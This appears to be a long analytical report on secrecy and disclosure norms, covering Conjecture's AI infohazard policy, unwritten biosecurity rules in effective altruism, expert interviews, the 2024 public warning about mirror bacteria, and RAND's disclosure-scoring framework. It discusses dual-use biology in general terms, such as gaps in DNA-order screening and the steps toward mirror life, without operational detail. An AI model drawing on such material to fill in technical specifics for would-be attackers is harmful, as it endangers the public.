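Millidge argues that secrecy inside an organisation slows people down, because they can't ask colleagues for help, and implies that they don't trust each other. Conjecture had a fair answer about trust. It was mainly trying to prevent accidents, which happen to honest people too, and it wrote that a company of infallible people would not need to keep secrets from its own staff. It largely agreed with him about the delay. In its list of considerations, Conjecture described 99% of ideas as "brain food" whose entire value comes from sharing them, which is hard to reconcile with making every conceivably hazardous project secret.

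Like the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, Millidge observed that access to secrets brings status, so researchers start to treat work on a hazardous project as an honour. Conjecture had anticipated this and told staff that knowing a secret was no sign of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. It also wanted secrecy to carry no social penalty, so that nobody would feel awkward about refusing to answer a question. Yet removing that penalty could make the problem worse, because people are more likely to exaggerate a danger if doing so has no downside for them and makes their work sound important.

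Millidge's most serious warning is that leaders can deliberately abuse secrecy rules. They can refuse to explain a decision by claiming that the reasons are hazardous, stop employees from comparing notes about bad behaviour, and threaten those who speak out. He does not accuse anyone of having done this. Conjecture's rules offered some protection, since they excluded matters of reputation and promised that people who raised concerns in good faith would keep their jobs, except in particularly egregious cases of sharing hazardous information. But Conjecture also asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the chief executive, Leahy, normally judged whether someone had broken the rules deliberately, which would have given him a conflict of interest if the employee had a complaint about him.

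Millidge proposes that people call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions. The idea must advance AI more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It must also work on real systems at large scale, not be widely known among specialists, and have no use in making AI safer.

One commenter objected that the requirement to work at large scale would miss the most important discoveries. The first rockets could not compete with aeroplanes, and rocket fuel is unimpressive without a rocket, but inventing the fuel was still progress. A theory about part of the human brain might likewise bring AGI closer without improving any existing model. Millidge's standard also requires researchers to build and test something dangerous before deciding to keep it secret, and he admits that many alignment researchers have neither the wish nor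 the means to do so. He is right that secrecy needs more evidence than a worried feeling, but his four tests are too strict. A proper literature search and an expiry date for the secret would correct, with little risk, many of the mistakes he describes.

### What became of the policy

Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) reports that the policy bound all employees. Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. Anthropic, a developer of large language models, mentioned a formal review procedure for difficult cases but did not set out detailed rules. Conjecture had hoped to exchange secrets freely with organisations that had matching rules, but it had found almost none.

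The retrospective does not mention how many projects were secret, whether anyone leaked anything or whether outsiders reviewed any results. A LessWrong user had asked for a follow-up after six months and joked that the policy might prevent Conjecture from writing one.

Conjecture decided to publish research that it considered safe more quickly, including "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff", because it wanted more outside criticism. It had judged that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment and that it had spent too long polishing its papers. The change did not apply to hazardous work. Millidge later made much the same argument about feedback, which applies most strongly to the secret projects because the fewest people could correct them.

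By June 2023 Conjecture had turned to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike steps. The anonymous critics found the plan extremely ambitious but could not evaluate it properly because Conjecture withheld the details under its policy. They suggested that Conjecture share the details with a few trusted researchers. Conjecture dismissed the critique as a hit piece based on outdated information. It declined to reply point by point but offered to debate its strategy with anyone.

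The critics considered the policy stricter than they would recommend, but they doubted it would last. Conjecture had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, and the critics feared it would relax the rules if it needed to sell better products. Employees could lose their jobs for breaking the policy, but as far as the critics knew, Leahy or a majority of the owners could repeal it.

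## Unwritten rules among biosecurity researchers in effective altruism

Biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement avoid discussing specific biological threats in public and try not to think up new ones. No single organisation wrote or enforces this rule, whereas Conjecture had a similar secrecy policy and could fire an employee who broke it. The researchers' rule spreads through funders, institutes, courses and private conversations, and even people who follow it disagree about what it forbids.

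### How newcomers learn the rule

The clearest written version of these rules is *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), which offers advice for beginners. Chris Bakerlee worked on biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, and Tessa Alexanian has introduced many newcomers to the field. They stress that their guidance is not official policy. The 2024 version is for students on a course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation.

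Bakerlee and Alexanian ask students not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm, and to take their examples from well-known history. If a group needs an extreme scenario, it can imagine a respiratory virus that kills almost everyone it infects, as long as nobody speculates about how the virus would work. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise students to concentrate on defences that work against many diseases, such as better masks and cleaner indoor air, because students can study these without knowing much about any particular threat. They also recommend consulting other people, preferably senior ones, before publishing a blog post or organising a hackathon, to guard against the unilateralist's curse.

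The guidance lists topics that seem safe, such as past weapons programmes and already notorious papers, including the one on horsepox. It often allows a general fact but not the details. For example, students may mention that some companies that make DNA to order do not screen their customers properly, but shouldn't list the companies.

If a conversation becomes risky, anyone may interrupt, suggest a historical example instead, or speak to someone privately afterwards. They may also change the subject without saying why, to avoid drawing attention to the hazard. This is tactful, but the person who raised the topic may never learn why it was dangerous.

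Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the harm of early disclosure with an imaginary weapon that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If the design becomes widely known today instead of in ten years, the world faces the threat for 30 years instead of 20, or 50% longer. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but the increase is actually 2.5% of the existing risk. A total risk of 3%, for example, would rise to 3.075%. If the catastrophe killed a billion people, that would still mean 750,000 more deaths on average. But a student discussion is very unlikely to make a weapon design common knowledge. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that any one discussion will probably do little harm, but defend the rule because many groups brainstorming at once might do a lot.

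They also give several arguments for less caution. Secrecy makes it harder for people to coordinate, think inventively and join the field. They accept the complaint that their rule is awful for collective reasoning, replying "Agreed, it's awful." They tell academics not to panic if their project has only the usual potential for misuse, and they think it is sometimes right to describe a threat to the few people who could build a defence. They considered the published tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology fairly responsible, because the testers looked at known methods and the results could lead developers to improve their safeguards.

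Students who need advice can write to Bakerlee or to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. Newcomers may not want to reveal a foolish or alarming idea to someone who might later decide whether to fund them, so they can write anonymously or ask Alexanian, who does not award grants.

### Why a biological flaw differs from a software flaw

Computer security has almost the opposite culture. Researchers there attack systems to find their weaknesses, tell the company responsible, and publish the details after a fixed period, often about 90 days. In August 2023, Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had moved into biosecurity about a year earlier, compared the two cultures. He thought openness had helped computer security a great deal, and that someone from that field might find biosecurity's silence strange or even rotten.

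Kaufman defended the silence on the grounds that biological flaws are harder to fix and guard against than software flaws. When someone finds a software flaw, the company can repair its product, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users can usually protect themselves cheaply. Nobody sells or maintains the human body, and a remedy for one biological weakness can take years. A general remedy may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime may be extremely expensive.

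Kaufman asked readers to imagine a world where computer security had never developed as a field. Driverless cars and robot surgeons run on software full of old security holes, and the programmers who wrote it have moved on, so nobody remembers how it works. That world survives because the people capable of attacking it are busy with other things. Teaching everyone to find and publish security holes would be disastrous, and Kaufman thought biology was in much the same position. He found this sad, since open discussion would speed up the work, but he considered the current level of caution about right.

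The imaginary weapon shows why the time needed for a remedy matters. Suppose defenders could protect everyone two years after learning of the design. Publishing it today would expose people for two years, but if someone else would publish it in ten years anyway, silence would only postpone those two years of danger. Now suppose no remedy would be ready within 30 years. Publishing today would expose people for all 30 of those years instead of only the last 20.

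Defenders can do better still if they hear about the weapon privately and start on a remedy before anyone publishes. Gregory Lewis, lead author of the 2018 paper on information hazards, recommended this in comments on an online forum. He noted that computer security researchers also warn the affected company before they tell the public. He argued that in biology the people who can reduce a given risk, such as particular academics and officials, are usually few and easy to identify, so telling everyone else adds little benefit and much more danger. Lewis said he did almost no work that involved imagining attacks. For example, he would ask how disease surveillance was likely to improve, but not how someone might evade it.

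Kaufman's comparison also shows a weakness of private warnings. Software companies have often tried to hide flaws or silence the people who found them, and a publication deadline pressures them to act. A biologist who warns an official privately and promises never to publish cannot apply that pressure.

Some weaknesses in biosecurity have an owner who can fix them, such as a DNA company with poor screening. In 2006, journalists showed they could order part of a dangerous virus's genome. Bakerlee and Alexanian are unsure whether publicising such gaps does more good than harm, but think it probably does. The case for silence is therefore much stronger for weaknesses in the human body than for those in companies and regulations.

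Screening also shows that people can sometimes use a secret without learning it. DNA companies need to compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, but a public list would help attackers. One reader of Kaufman's comparison mentioned SecureDNA, a cryptographic system that checks an order without showing the company the list or letting outsiders reconstruct the order. This works because the company only needs a yes or no. A researcher deciding which threats to work on also needs the reasons.

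### What eleven experts said

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, asked specialists what they thought of this caution. Its *Anonymous answers* (2024) prints 11 answers about information hazards, drawn from interviews with more than a dozen people in government, foundations, universities and companies. All were at least midway through their careers. Some identified with effective altruism and others did not. 80,000 Hours published the interviews in September 2024, almost a year after conducting them. It chose people it considered trustworthy and established, so the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

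The grouping here is an interpretation, because 80,000 Hours did not group the answers. Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9 want more openness. Experts 10 and 11 lean towards caution, though Expert 10 mostly describes personal habits and could be placed in the middle. Experts 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 do not clearly favour either. Expert 8 is annoyed by colleagues who explain how to misuse an alarming paper, but also by people who refuse to discuss important subjects.

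Expert 7 makes the most serious accusation, that a few people have used concerns about information hazards to gain "a great deal of power and influence" in the field. Expert 7 likes most of them, but thinks they make too many mistakes in work that can be checked to deserve so much trust in work that can't. Expert 7 suspects that their ideas about which threats matter contain severe errors that outsiders cannot find. This is one person's impression, and 80,000 Hours gives no examples, but the reasoning is sound because secret work gets the least correction. Expert 7 still keeps the secrets to remain trustworthy.

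Expert 3 had trouble even finding out what problem the field was trying to solve, because colleagues would not describe it. Expert 3 thinks a small group of people with similar backgrounds will overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and that people who refuse to explain themselves invite resentment and ridicule. They also met many young researchers outside effective altruism who worried that someone might misuse their work and were delighted to learn that others shared the concern.

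Expert 11 wants to tell the public about a threat only when there is no other way to reach the people who need to know. Expert 11 worries most about attention hazards, and compares them to the mere possibility of an atomic bomb, which was a closely guarded secret in the early 1940s. In this view, biosecurity needs more experts but should never become a mass movement.

Experts 3 and 11 disagree mainly about how many people the work requires. If a few dozen specialists already know what to build, keeping the threats secret from everyone else does little harm. But secrecy could do a lot of harm if those specialists have misunderstood the problem, or if the solution needs engineers and social scientists they have never met.

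Experts 5 and 9 think attackers gain less from open discussion than cautious people fear. Expert 5 argues that exciting stories about easily made superweapons inspire dangerous people, and that an honest account of the expense, the years of work and the chance of getting caught would discourage them. This is a good reason to avoid exaggeration, but it is less reassuring about sharing technical details than it was in 2024, because language models now give novices more help. Expert 9 points out that fixing many weaknesses requires political action, which governments will not take if nobody tells them about the problem.

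None of the experts wanted to publish instructions for making a weapon. Even Expert 3 distinguished between telling a small circle and issuing a press release. Several wanted better ways to share information selectively. Expert 2, who works in government, can report a weakness to people with the power to act and has rules for classifying the information. An academic who finds the same weakness may have no such contacts or rules, and a norm that only requires silence gives them no one to report it to.

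### When nobody will explain the danger

Some members of the community had been making similar complaints for years. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish warned in *Bioinfohazards* (2019) that people could end a discussion by calling something an information hazard and then refuse to explain why, because the explanation might be hazardous too. They took the dangers of disclosure seriously and gave many examples, but thought effective altruists had neglected the dangers of secrecy.

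One danger of secrecy is that nobody stops risky work. In 1972 a graduate student told other students about a gene-transfer experiment her laboratory was considering. The laboratory thought properly about what could go wrong only after another scientist objected. If she had kept the plan private, the warning might have come too late. Crawford and colleagues also feared that talented people would avoid a field that seemed empty, and that those who found the rules too strict would start discussion groups with hardly any rules.

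Lewis replied that information hazards were often not the main reason for the silence. Biosecurity is an old field with powerful interests and delicate politics, and a clumsy newcomer can offend people whose help everyone needs. Expert 8 similarly said that governments may avoid accusing another country of having a weapons programme because they want to work with it later. A grantmaker at Effective Giving listed other reasons for saying little, including lack of time, relationships with donors and public relations.

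These may all be good reasons for discretion, but they do not justify the same degree of secrecy as a danger to millions of people. Calling a politically awkward subject an information hazard makes it sound too dangerous to question. A co-author of *Bioinfohazards* told Lewis that many effective altruists seemed to understand the idea of an information hazard better than they understood biology.

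The philosopher David Thorstad, who is outside the field, argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the risks* that leading effective altruists' estimates of a 1% to 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe from biology by 2100 are somewhat too high. He had trouble getting them to say what the threat was. He reports that they refused when he suggested taking their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment. One of them said they understood why he could not believe claims they would not defend in detail.

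Researchers may have reasons not to tell a government, since some governments have run biological weapons programmes. But Lewis recommends telling responsible officials, so the community's own principles allow some outside review. Without that review, Thorstad has good reason to give the estimates little weight, even if the undisclosed arguments for them are correct.

A junior researcher funded by Open Philanthropy made a more detailed criticism. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023) argues that the funder controlled all efforts to recruit and support effective altruists in biosecurity, and that its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time to explain their reasoning. As a result, the post argues, junior people deferred to senior ones without understanding why. A colleague quoted in the post described a "gospel" of a few approved projects, mostly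 protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which left newcomers reluctant to look for others.

The rule can also affect which projects people choose. One researcher said they had favoured technologies with little potential for misuse, partly because they did not want to keep secrets, even though a more sensitive technology might have done more good. They added that secret work gives junior people less to show future employers.

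The author gave protective equipment as an example of a policy that is hard to justify without describing the threat. Buying powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and they would last only about five years. A government would want to know why it needed them, and a full answer might require details that advocates were unwilling to give. An adviser quoted in the post said that advocates who hid their reasoning were already making other biosecurity specialists suspicious.

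### A hotline and a private forum

The 2023 post recommends better ways of managing the danger rather than less caution. It recommends a manual and calls Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance a good start, though that guidance was for reading groups and did not cover blogs, shared documents or conversations with language models. The post also proposes a private, moderated online forum with restricted membership, and a hotline that newcomers could text to ask whether an idea was hazardous and where they could discuss it.

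A hotline could correct a needless worry within minutes, and only one more person would have to hear the idea. It would work best if the adviser also gave reasons when it was safe, since a newcomer who hears only yes or no will keep depending on senior colleagues. It would also help if the adviser did not work for the main funder.

A private forum would let many people correct one another, but secrets would be harder to keep. By the calculation Conjecture used for its staff, a forum of 100 people who are each 99% likely to keep a secret has a 37% chance of avoiding a leak. Such a forum would suit material that is too sensitive for the open internet but would not be disastrous if it leaked, such as comparisons of general strategies. The most dangerous ideas would need a much smaller audience.

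One commenter thought policy advocates rarely needed to mention deliberate attacks, because they could justify most defensive measures by the risk of natural pandemics and most preventive ones by the risk of laboratory accidents. This is safe and often honest, since a good mask protects people wherever a disease comes from. But the threat affects how much to buy. A stockpile large enough for a bad flu season might be useless in the disaster its advocates actually fear. If they ask for the larger stockpile and mention only flu, officials may reasonably conclude that the risk doesn't justify the amount requested.

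Alexanian expected several objections to the guidance. Some colleagues wanted formal rules instead of gentle interruptions between friends. More cautious people might think the guidance itself drew attention to the possibility of inventing dangerous things, while less cautious people might think it encouraged too much deference. The 2023 post expressed concern that even such an abstract complaint about secrecy might somehow be hazardous, which suggests how far the habit had spread.

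### More public reasoning since 2025

In October 2025 Snyder-Beattie published his team's strategy in *The Four Pillars*. It relies on protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out, early detection, and medicines developed after an outbreak begins. He argues that no list of possible threats could be complete, so defenders should use facts that apply to every threat. For example, any germ that infects people has to enter the body, and a good enough mask blocks the route that is hardest to protect.

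This approach lets researchers explain much of the strategy without describing a weapon. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that when his team studied threats to farming, listing ways to destroy crops would have created many information hazards, so a researcher assumed that every crop died at once and could never grow again. The researcher then calculated how many people could survive and found that the United States could feed its whole population for about 500 years on bacteria grown with natural gas, using about 15% of the country's gas production. Snyder-Beattie concluded that threats to farming deserved less of his team's money than threats to human bodies.

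Publishing the numbers also let other people check them. The interview transcript includes several corrections by Snyder-Beattie, including one that raises the cost of the gas-fed food system from $200 billion to about $500 billion. The strategy also partly addresses the 2023 complaint about the price of respirators. It favours simpler reusable masks that cost less than $50, so equipping the same 80 million people would cost at most $4 billion instead of $40 billion. These masks protect less well than powered respirators, and whether they are good enough depends partly on the threat, but people can debate most of this in public.

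In a later post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie estimates that attacks on human bodies account for more than 95% of the existential risk from biology. A companion post attributes roughly 80% of the risk of the worst catastrophes to terrorists and other non-state groups, 15% to states and 5% to accidents by well-meaning scientists, leaving aside AI systems acting on their own. He warns that this breakdown rests on rough judgement. A reader thanked his team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for communicating more openly and giving the community more common knowledge.

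The change is only partial. Snyder-Beattie writes that he knows of numerous cases where assumptions about particular threats proved wrong, but that he will not describe them publicly. Readers can therefore challenge his conclusions and arithmetic, but not all of his evidence. Newcomers may also continue to defer to the same people. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, which introduces a new training programme, draws particularly on the thinking of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. The programme's students can at least read the reasoning for themselves, which the junior researcher in 2023 often could not do.

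Snyder-Beattie still thinks it is usually a mistake to investigate a danger and publish the findings to warn other scientists, because well-meaning research rarely leads to catastrophe by accident. He makes one big exception, for mirror bacteria, which scientists had hoped to create before they understood the danger.

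## Mirror bacteria: from private discussion to public warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned against creating mirror bacteria. None exist, but some of the 38 had hoped to build them. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses one form of each, so all natural DNA, for example, is built from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and sensors made for the ordinary forms would fit the mirror forms poorly. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that an infection could therefore grow in the body almost unopposed. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria would mostly fail too, so mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water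 and repeatedly infect people, animals and plants. The scientists could not rule out fatal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

### From a workshop to a working group

In 1992, after chemists built a mirror-image protein, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski of Purdue University pointed out in print that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life. They advised anyone hoping to create such life to think about this "in detail before getting started" (quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*), but few people did. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. The foundation awarded a $3 million grant that year. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute,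 who attended, later said that the meeting had included no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had criticised the horsepox publicity, to study biosecurity problems that included mirror life. Accounts differ on who raised the subject first. Ornes says an unnamed member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group did, while Zimmer (2024) reports in the *New York Times* that Esvelt took his own worries to Open Philanthropy. Both could be true if the funder asked a general question and Esvelt gave an alarming answer.

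In February 2022 Esvelt described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. In late 2023 and early 2024 experts tried more formally to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy went to see Glass, who recalled that the longer they talked, the more he "started feeling ill".

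By mid-2024 Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak were leading a working group. James Smith, who helped coordinate it, told 80,000 Hours that its members met on video calls and argued over the wording of their article in a shared document. The article appeared in *Science* on 12 December, with a 299-page technical report.

Open Philanthropy paid for early research, supplied staff and helped bring the scientists together. It is also one of several funders of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit Smith now directs. Outsiders may wonder whether a funder this involved simply found people who agreed with it, but several authors had good reasons to resist the conclusion. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant, and she probably would not have given up the work unless she believed the danger was real.

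### What stayed private

According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, the scientists mostly talked in small private meetings until late 2024. A few weeks before the *Science* article came out, Glass briefed a committee of synthetic biologists on condition that they tell nobody. The accepted manuscript still has "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" at the top of each page.

The group warned officials in advance, much as Gregory Lewis had recommended for biological threats in general. Relman briefed policymakers at the White House and the National Security Agency. Others spoke to the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian science funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass said they were trying "to not blindside anybody". After informing so many people, the group could hardly have gone back to keeping the matter private.

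Keeping the discussion private delayed the end of the research. Esvelt started studying the danger in the same year that the National Science Foundation started funding the work, but Adamala and her colleagues stopped only after the conversations of 2023 and 2024. The delay probably did little harm, since nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, and it gave the group time to look for errors before making an announcement that would have been hard to take back.

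The participants have said little about their disagreements. Smith says they thought a lot about the risk of giving someone the idea, but the published accounts don't name anyone who argued for silence or report how many of the scientists consulted remained unconvinced. Anyone who declined to sign would be missing from the list of authors.

The participants also don't say whether they removed technical details from the report, though they clearly included some. The report discusses at length whether anyone could make mirror bacteria, and its explanation of the decision to publish even mentions a dangerous modification that well-meaning scientists would probably want. The authors judged that the report would be of very little use to someone hoping to cause harm in the near future.

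### Why the authors published

At the front of the technical report, the authors concede that publishing it "inevitably draws attention" to something potentially destructive, and that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it. They give two reasons for publishing anyway.

One argument for going public was that well-meaning scientists were on course to create mirror bacteria. Several research groups wanted to make them, and some had public funding. If nobody spoke up, these groups would either succeed or notice the danger much later, with less time to respond. Smith found this argument the most persuasive.

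The other reason concerns people who would want to use the bacteria as a weapon. The authors thought making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. A reckless group could not manage this alone, but legitimate scientists might unwittingly do most of the work for it. The project could stay out of reach for a long time if those scientists avoid making certain critical components and suppliers watch who buys the key materials, but they will only do so if they know why it matters.

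The crude formula for the value of silence is (b − d) × T − e. The harm bad actors could do with the finding, b, was close to zero for at least ten years because nobody could act on it. The harm defenders could prevent, d, was large because the defenders included the people most likely to build the organism. There was therefore little reason to stay silent in 2024. But b could grow as the technology improves, so in the long run the decision to publish looks good only if it leads to rules that work.

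Jeff Kaufman's argument for silence, that nobody can quickly repair the human body, applies here as well. Adamala and colleagues doubt that any drug or other countermeasure could protect more than a fraction of the living world. But not building the organism is a simple remedy, and they think little would be lost because chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Timing also explains how Esvelt could object to publicising horsepox and then help publicise mirror bacteria. A laboratory could have used the horsepox methods straight away, whereas nobody can yet build mirror bacteria.

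Private persuasion had already worked on Adamala and her colleagues, but the group needed to go further. The Chinese and German governments had also funded mirror biology, and a promise among acquaintances does not bind a newcomer who has never heard of it. Funders and legislators also have to name a project in order to publicly refuse to support it or to ban it.

### What publication changed

In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed on limits to their own research 50 years earlier. They said nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Nobody at the meeting argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to a news report in *Science* that the authors quoted in slides for the National Academies, the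 US scientific advisory body. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

Larger and more official bodies then took up the subject. Scientists debated it in Manchester in September 2025, and Smithsonian Magazine (2025) reported that the National Academies would hold a workshop later that month. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The British government concluded that the creation of mirror life should be prevented, and a German expert committee endorsed the analysis of the risks. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the dangers.

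Secret talks could not have produced most of this. Publication also brought in people who had no part in the original project. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, agreed with the conclusions and called the decision to share them "a role model of responsible science today".

### Objections from other scientists

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and that people should not confuse them with mirror-image molecular biology, which might yield medicines. Zhu and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Zhu's commentary on the question appeared in *Nature* in the week of the Manchester conference, according to the blog post *Mirror Life* (2025).

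Adamala and colleagues agree with much of this. They wrote that the capability was probably at least a decade away and proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine. They differ from Zhu mainly in wanting to act well before anyone is close to having it. Smith argues that a pause, unlike the publication of a method, can be reversed if the danger proves exaggerated.

Estimates of how long it will take to create mirror bacteria vary widely. Smith says most synthetic biologists in the area expect it to take 10 to 30 years, and some people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. He says George Church, the Harvard geneticist, thinks it might happen within a couple of years. Church signed the article that said "at least a decade", so its signers seem to have held quite different opinions. Smith also thinks the usual estimates allow too little for advanced AI. However,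 much of the remaining work is trial and error in a laboratory, where he expects AI to help less than it does with design.

The dispute about immunity is harder to settle. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he recalled thinking. He changed his mind when he considered that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies in large numbers, and that detection depends heavily on handedness. He became one of the 38 authors. Some experimental evidence supports his concern. McCarty and Moorhouse report that mice injected with mirror proteins produced no detectable antibodies, though they did respond to the ordinary versions.

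Other scientists point out that molecules called glycans occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, even in germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Smith accepts that some defences would probably still work but doubts they would be enough. He cites a rare inherited disorder that disables one part of the immune system. Without a bone marrow transplant, about three-quarters of patients die before age ten.

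This is a good reason to worry, but the evidence is indirect. The patients die of ordinary germs, which are well adapted to living in people, whereas an unmodified mirror bacterium would find less to eat and probably grow more slowly. Smith's first question was what such a bacterium would eat. Some nutrients have no handedness, and experiments show that ordinary bacteria can live on these alone. The authors are less sure about plants, which rely more on physical barriers. McCarty and Moorhouse observe that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

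Nobody can test the prediction directly without making a mirror bacterium, but scientists can partly test it, safely, by studying ordinary bacteria in mirror-image surroundings. Under the laws of physics, these should behave exactly as mirror bacteria would in ordinary surroundings. Early results suggest that natural substances would poison mirror bacteria only at higher concentrations than they usually reach in the environment or in blood. Both sides also favour studying how the immune system reacts to harmless mirror molecules.

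Smith doubts, however, that a few experiments could show that mirror bacteria as a whole are safe, because the term covers a vast range of possible species. If he is right, the authors' promise to reconsider if compelling evidence of safety emerges would mean less, because critics would struggle to supply that evidence. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranks the danger at "about position 382" on a list of threats to humanity, but he still wants the research and the discussion to continue.

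### Where research should stop

Hardly anyone now defends making a living mirror bacterium, so the practical argument is about earlier steps. Adamala would stop before the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Zhu wants to develop it because it might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. Smith points out that a mirror ribosome could not reproduce and would be harmless in itself. The risk depends on how much difficult work would remain to get from the ribosome to a living bacterium, which nobody knows.

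Smith thinks a rule that lets researchers go up to the final step would be too weak. Most scientists opposed editing the genes of human embryos to produce babies, but the technique was available and one of them did it anyway. A limit at an earlier step would leave time to react when someone crosses it. It would also forbid more research that is harmless, which is Zhu's complaint.

Governments would need new kinds of rules to enforce such a limit. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that artificial cells fit poorly into oversight based on particular organisms and genetic sequences. A mirror bacterium is an extreme example, since no list of known germs would include it. Smith would consider the problem basically solved if scientists firmly rejected mirror life, governments regulated the technologies leading to it, and security services guarded against it as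 they guard against nuclear terrorism. Of these three, only the rejection by scientists has progressed far.

By late 2026 the moratorium was still a recommendation. In July, Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reported that prevention was proving harder than one might expect from the wide agreement among scientists. In November RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), which describes the policy discussions as still emerging. It estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, the same range given in the *Science* article in early 2025. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Matthew Nicotra worked on both publications. The *Science* article gave no probability of a catastrophe, so there is no original figure for later research to revise.

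### A worst case that outsiders could examine

Publication led newspapers and magazines around the world to cover the idea, and Smith says that writers on AI risk now use mirror bacteria in their scenarios. He is now most concerned about people who might one day make the bacteria deliberately. Such people are much more likely to have heard of the idea than they were in 2023. This attention hazard is small while nobody can build the organism, but people will still know of the idea when somebody can. Regulators may be less alert by then, since the alarm over horsepox faded within two years.

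In return, sceptical outsiders such as David Thorstad got a detailed worst case to judge for themselves, after years of unexplained warnings. Earlier public examples, such as the bird flu experiments, did not come with 299 pages of argument about how they might threaten most complex life. An immunologist can now read the reasoning and object to a particular step, as critics did when they brought up glycans.

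The mirror bacteria case may not be typical, though. The authors could describe the bacteria openly because nobody could make them yet. By the same reasoning, researchers would keep quiet about a threat that someone could carry out next year. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell whether the fears that remain secret would hold up under similar scrutiny.

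## RAND's Meselson Center: scoring whether a finding should be released

Researchers who discover a threat that someone could carry out next year have to decide whom to tell and what to leave out of their report. A government expert told 80,000 Hours that researchers outside government needed guidelines for this, and in October 2025 RAND's Meselson Center, which works on preventing large-scale biological catastrophes, published some. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) asks researchers to score the likelihood and consequences of misuse, and the scores suggest what to release. Conjecture's three levels specified who could know about a project without assessing how dangerous it was.

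The Center wrote the framework for its own studies but hoped other institutions would adapt it. Open Philanthropy and other donors paid for the work, and RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

### Why federal rules did not fit

Since 2012 the US government has issued a series of policies on dual-use research of concern. Atanda and colleagues found them too narrow because they mostly cover a federal list of dangerous microbes and toxins, and work that contributes fairly directly to misusing them. RAND's researchers also study AI in biology, mirror life and the biotechnology industry. Their findings may be dangerous even if they never handle a microbe, for example when an analyst notices a gap in a country's defences.

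Atanda and colleagues also describe the reviews under these policies as slow and opaque. In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had handled the bird flu papers, acknowledged that earlier policies caught only a small fraction of the relevant work.

The Center kept the government's definition of dual-use research of concern but applied it only to information. Its procedure therefore leaves out equipment, materials and organisms, and Atanda and colleagues warn that a laboratory would need more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, has a similar gap because it is still developing its rules for computational research. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) tells funders to use whatever other guidelines they have in the meantime.

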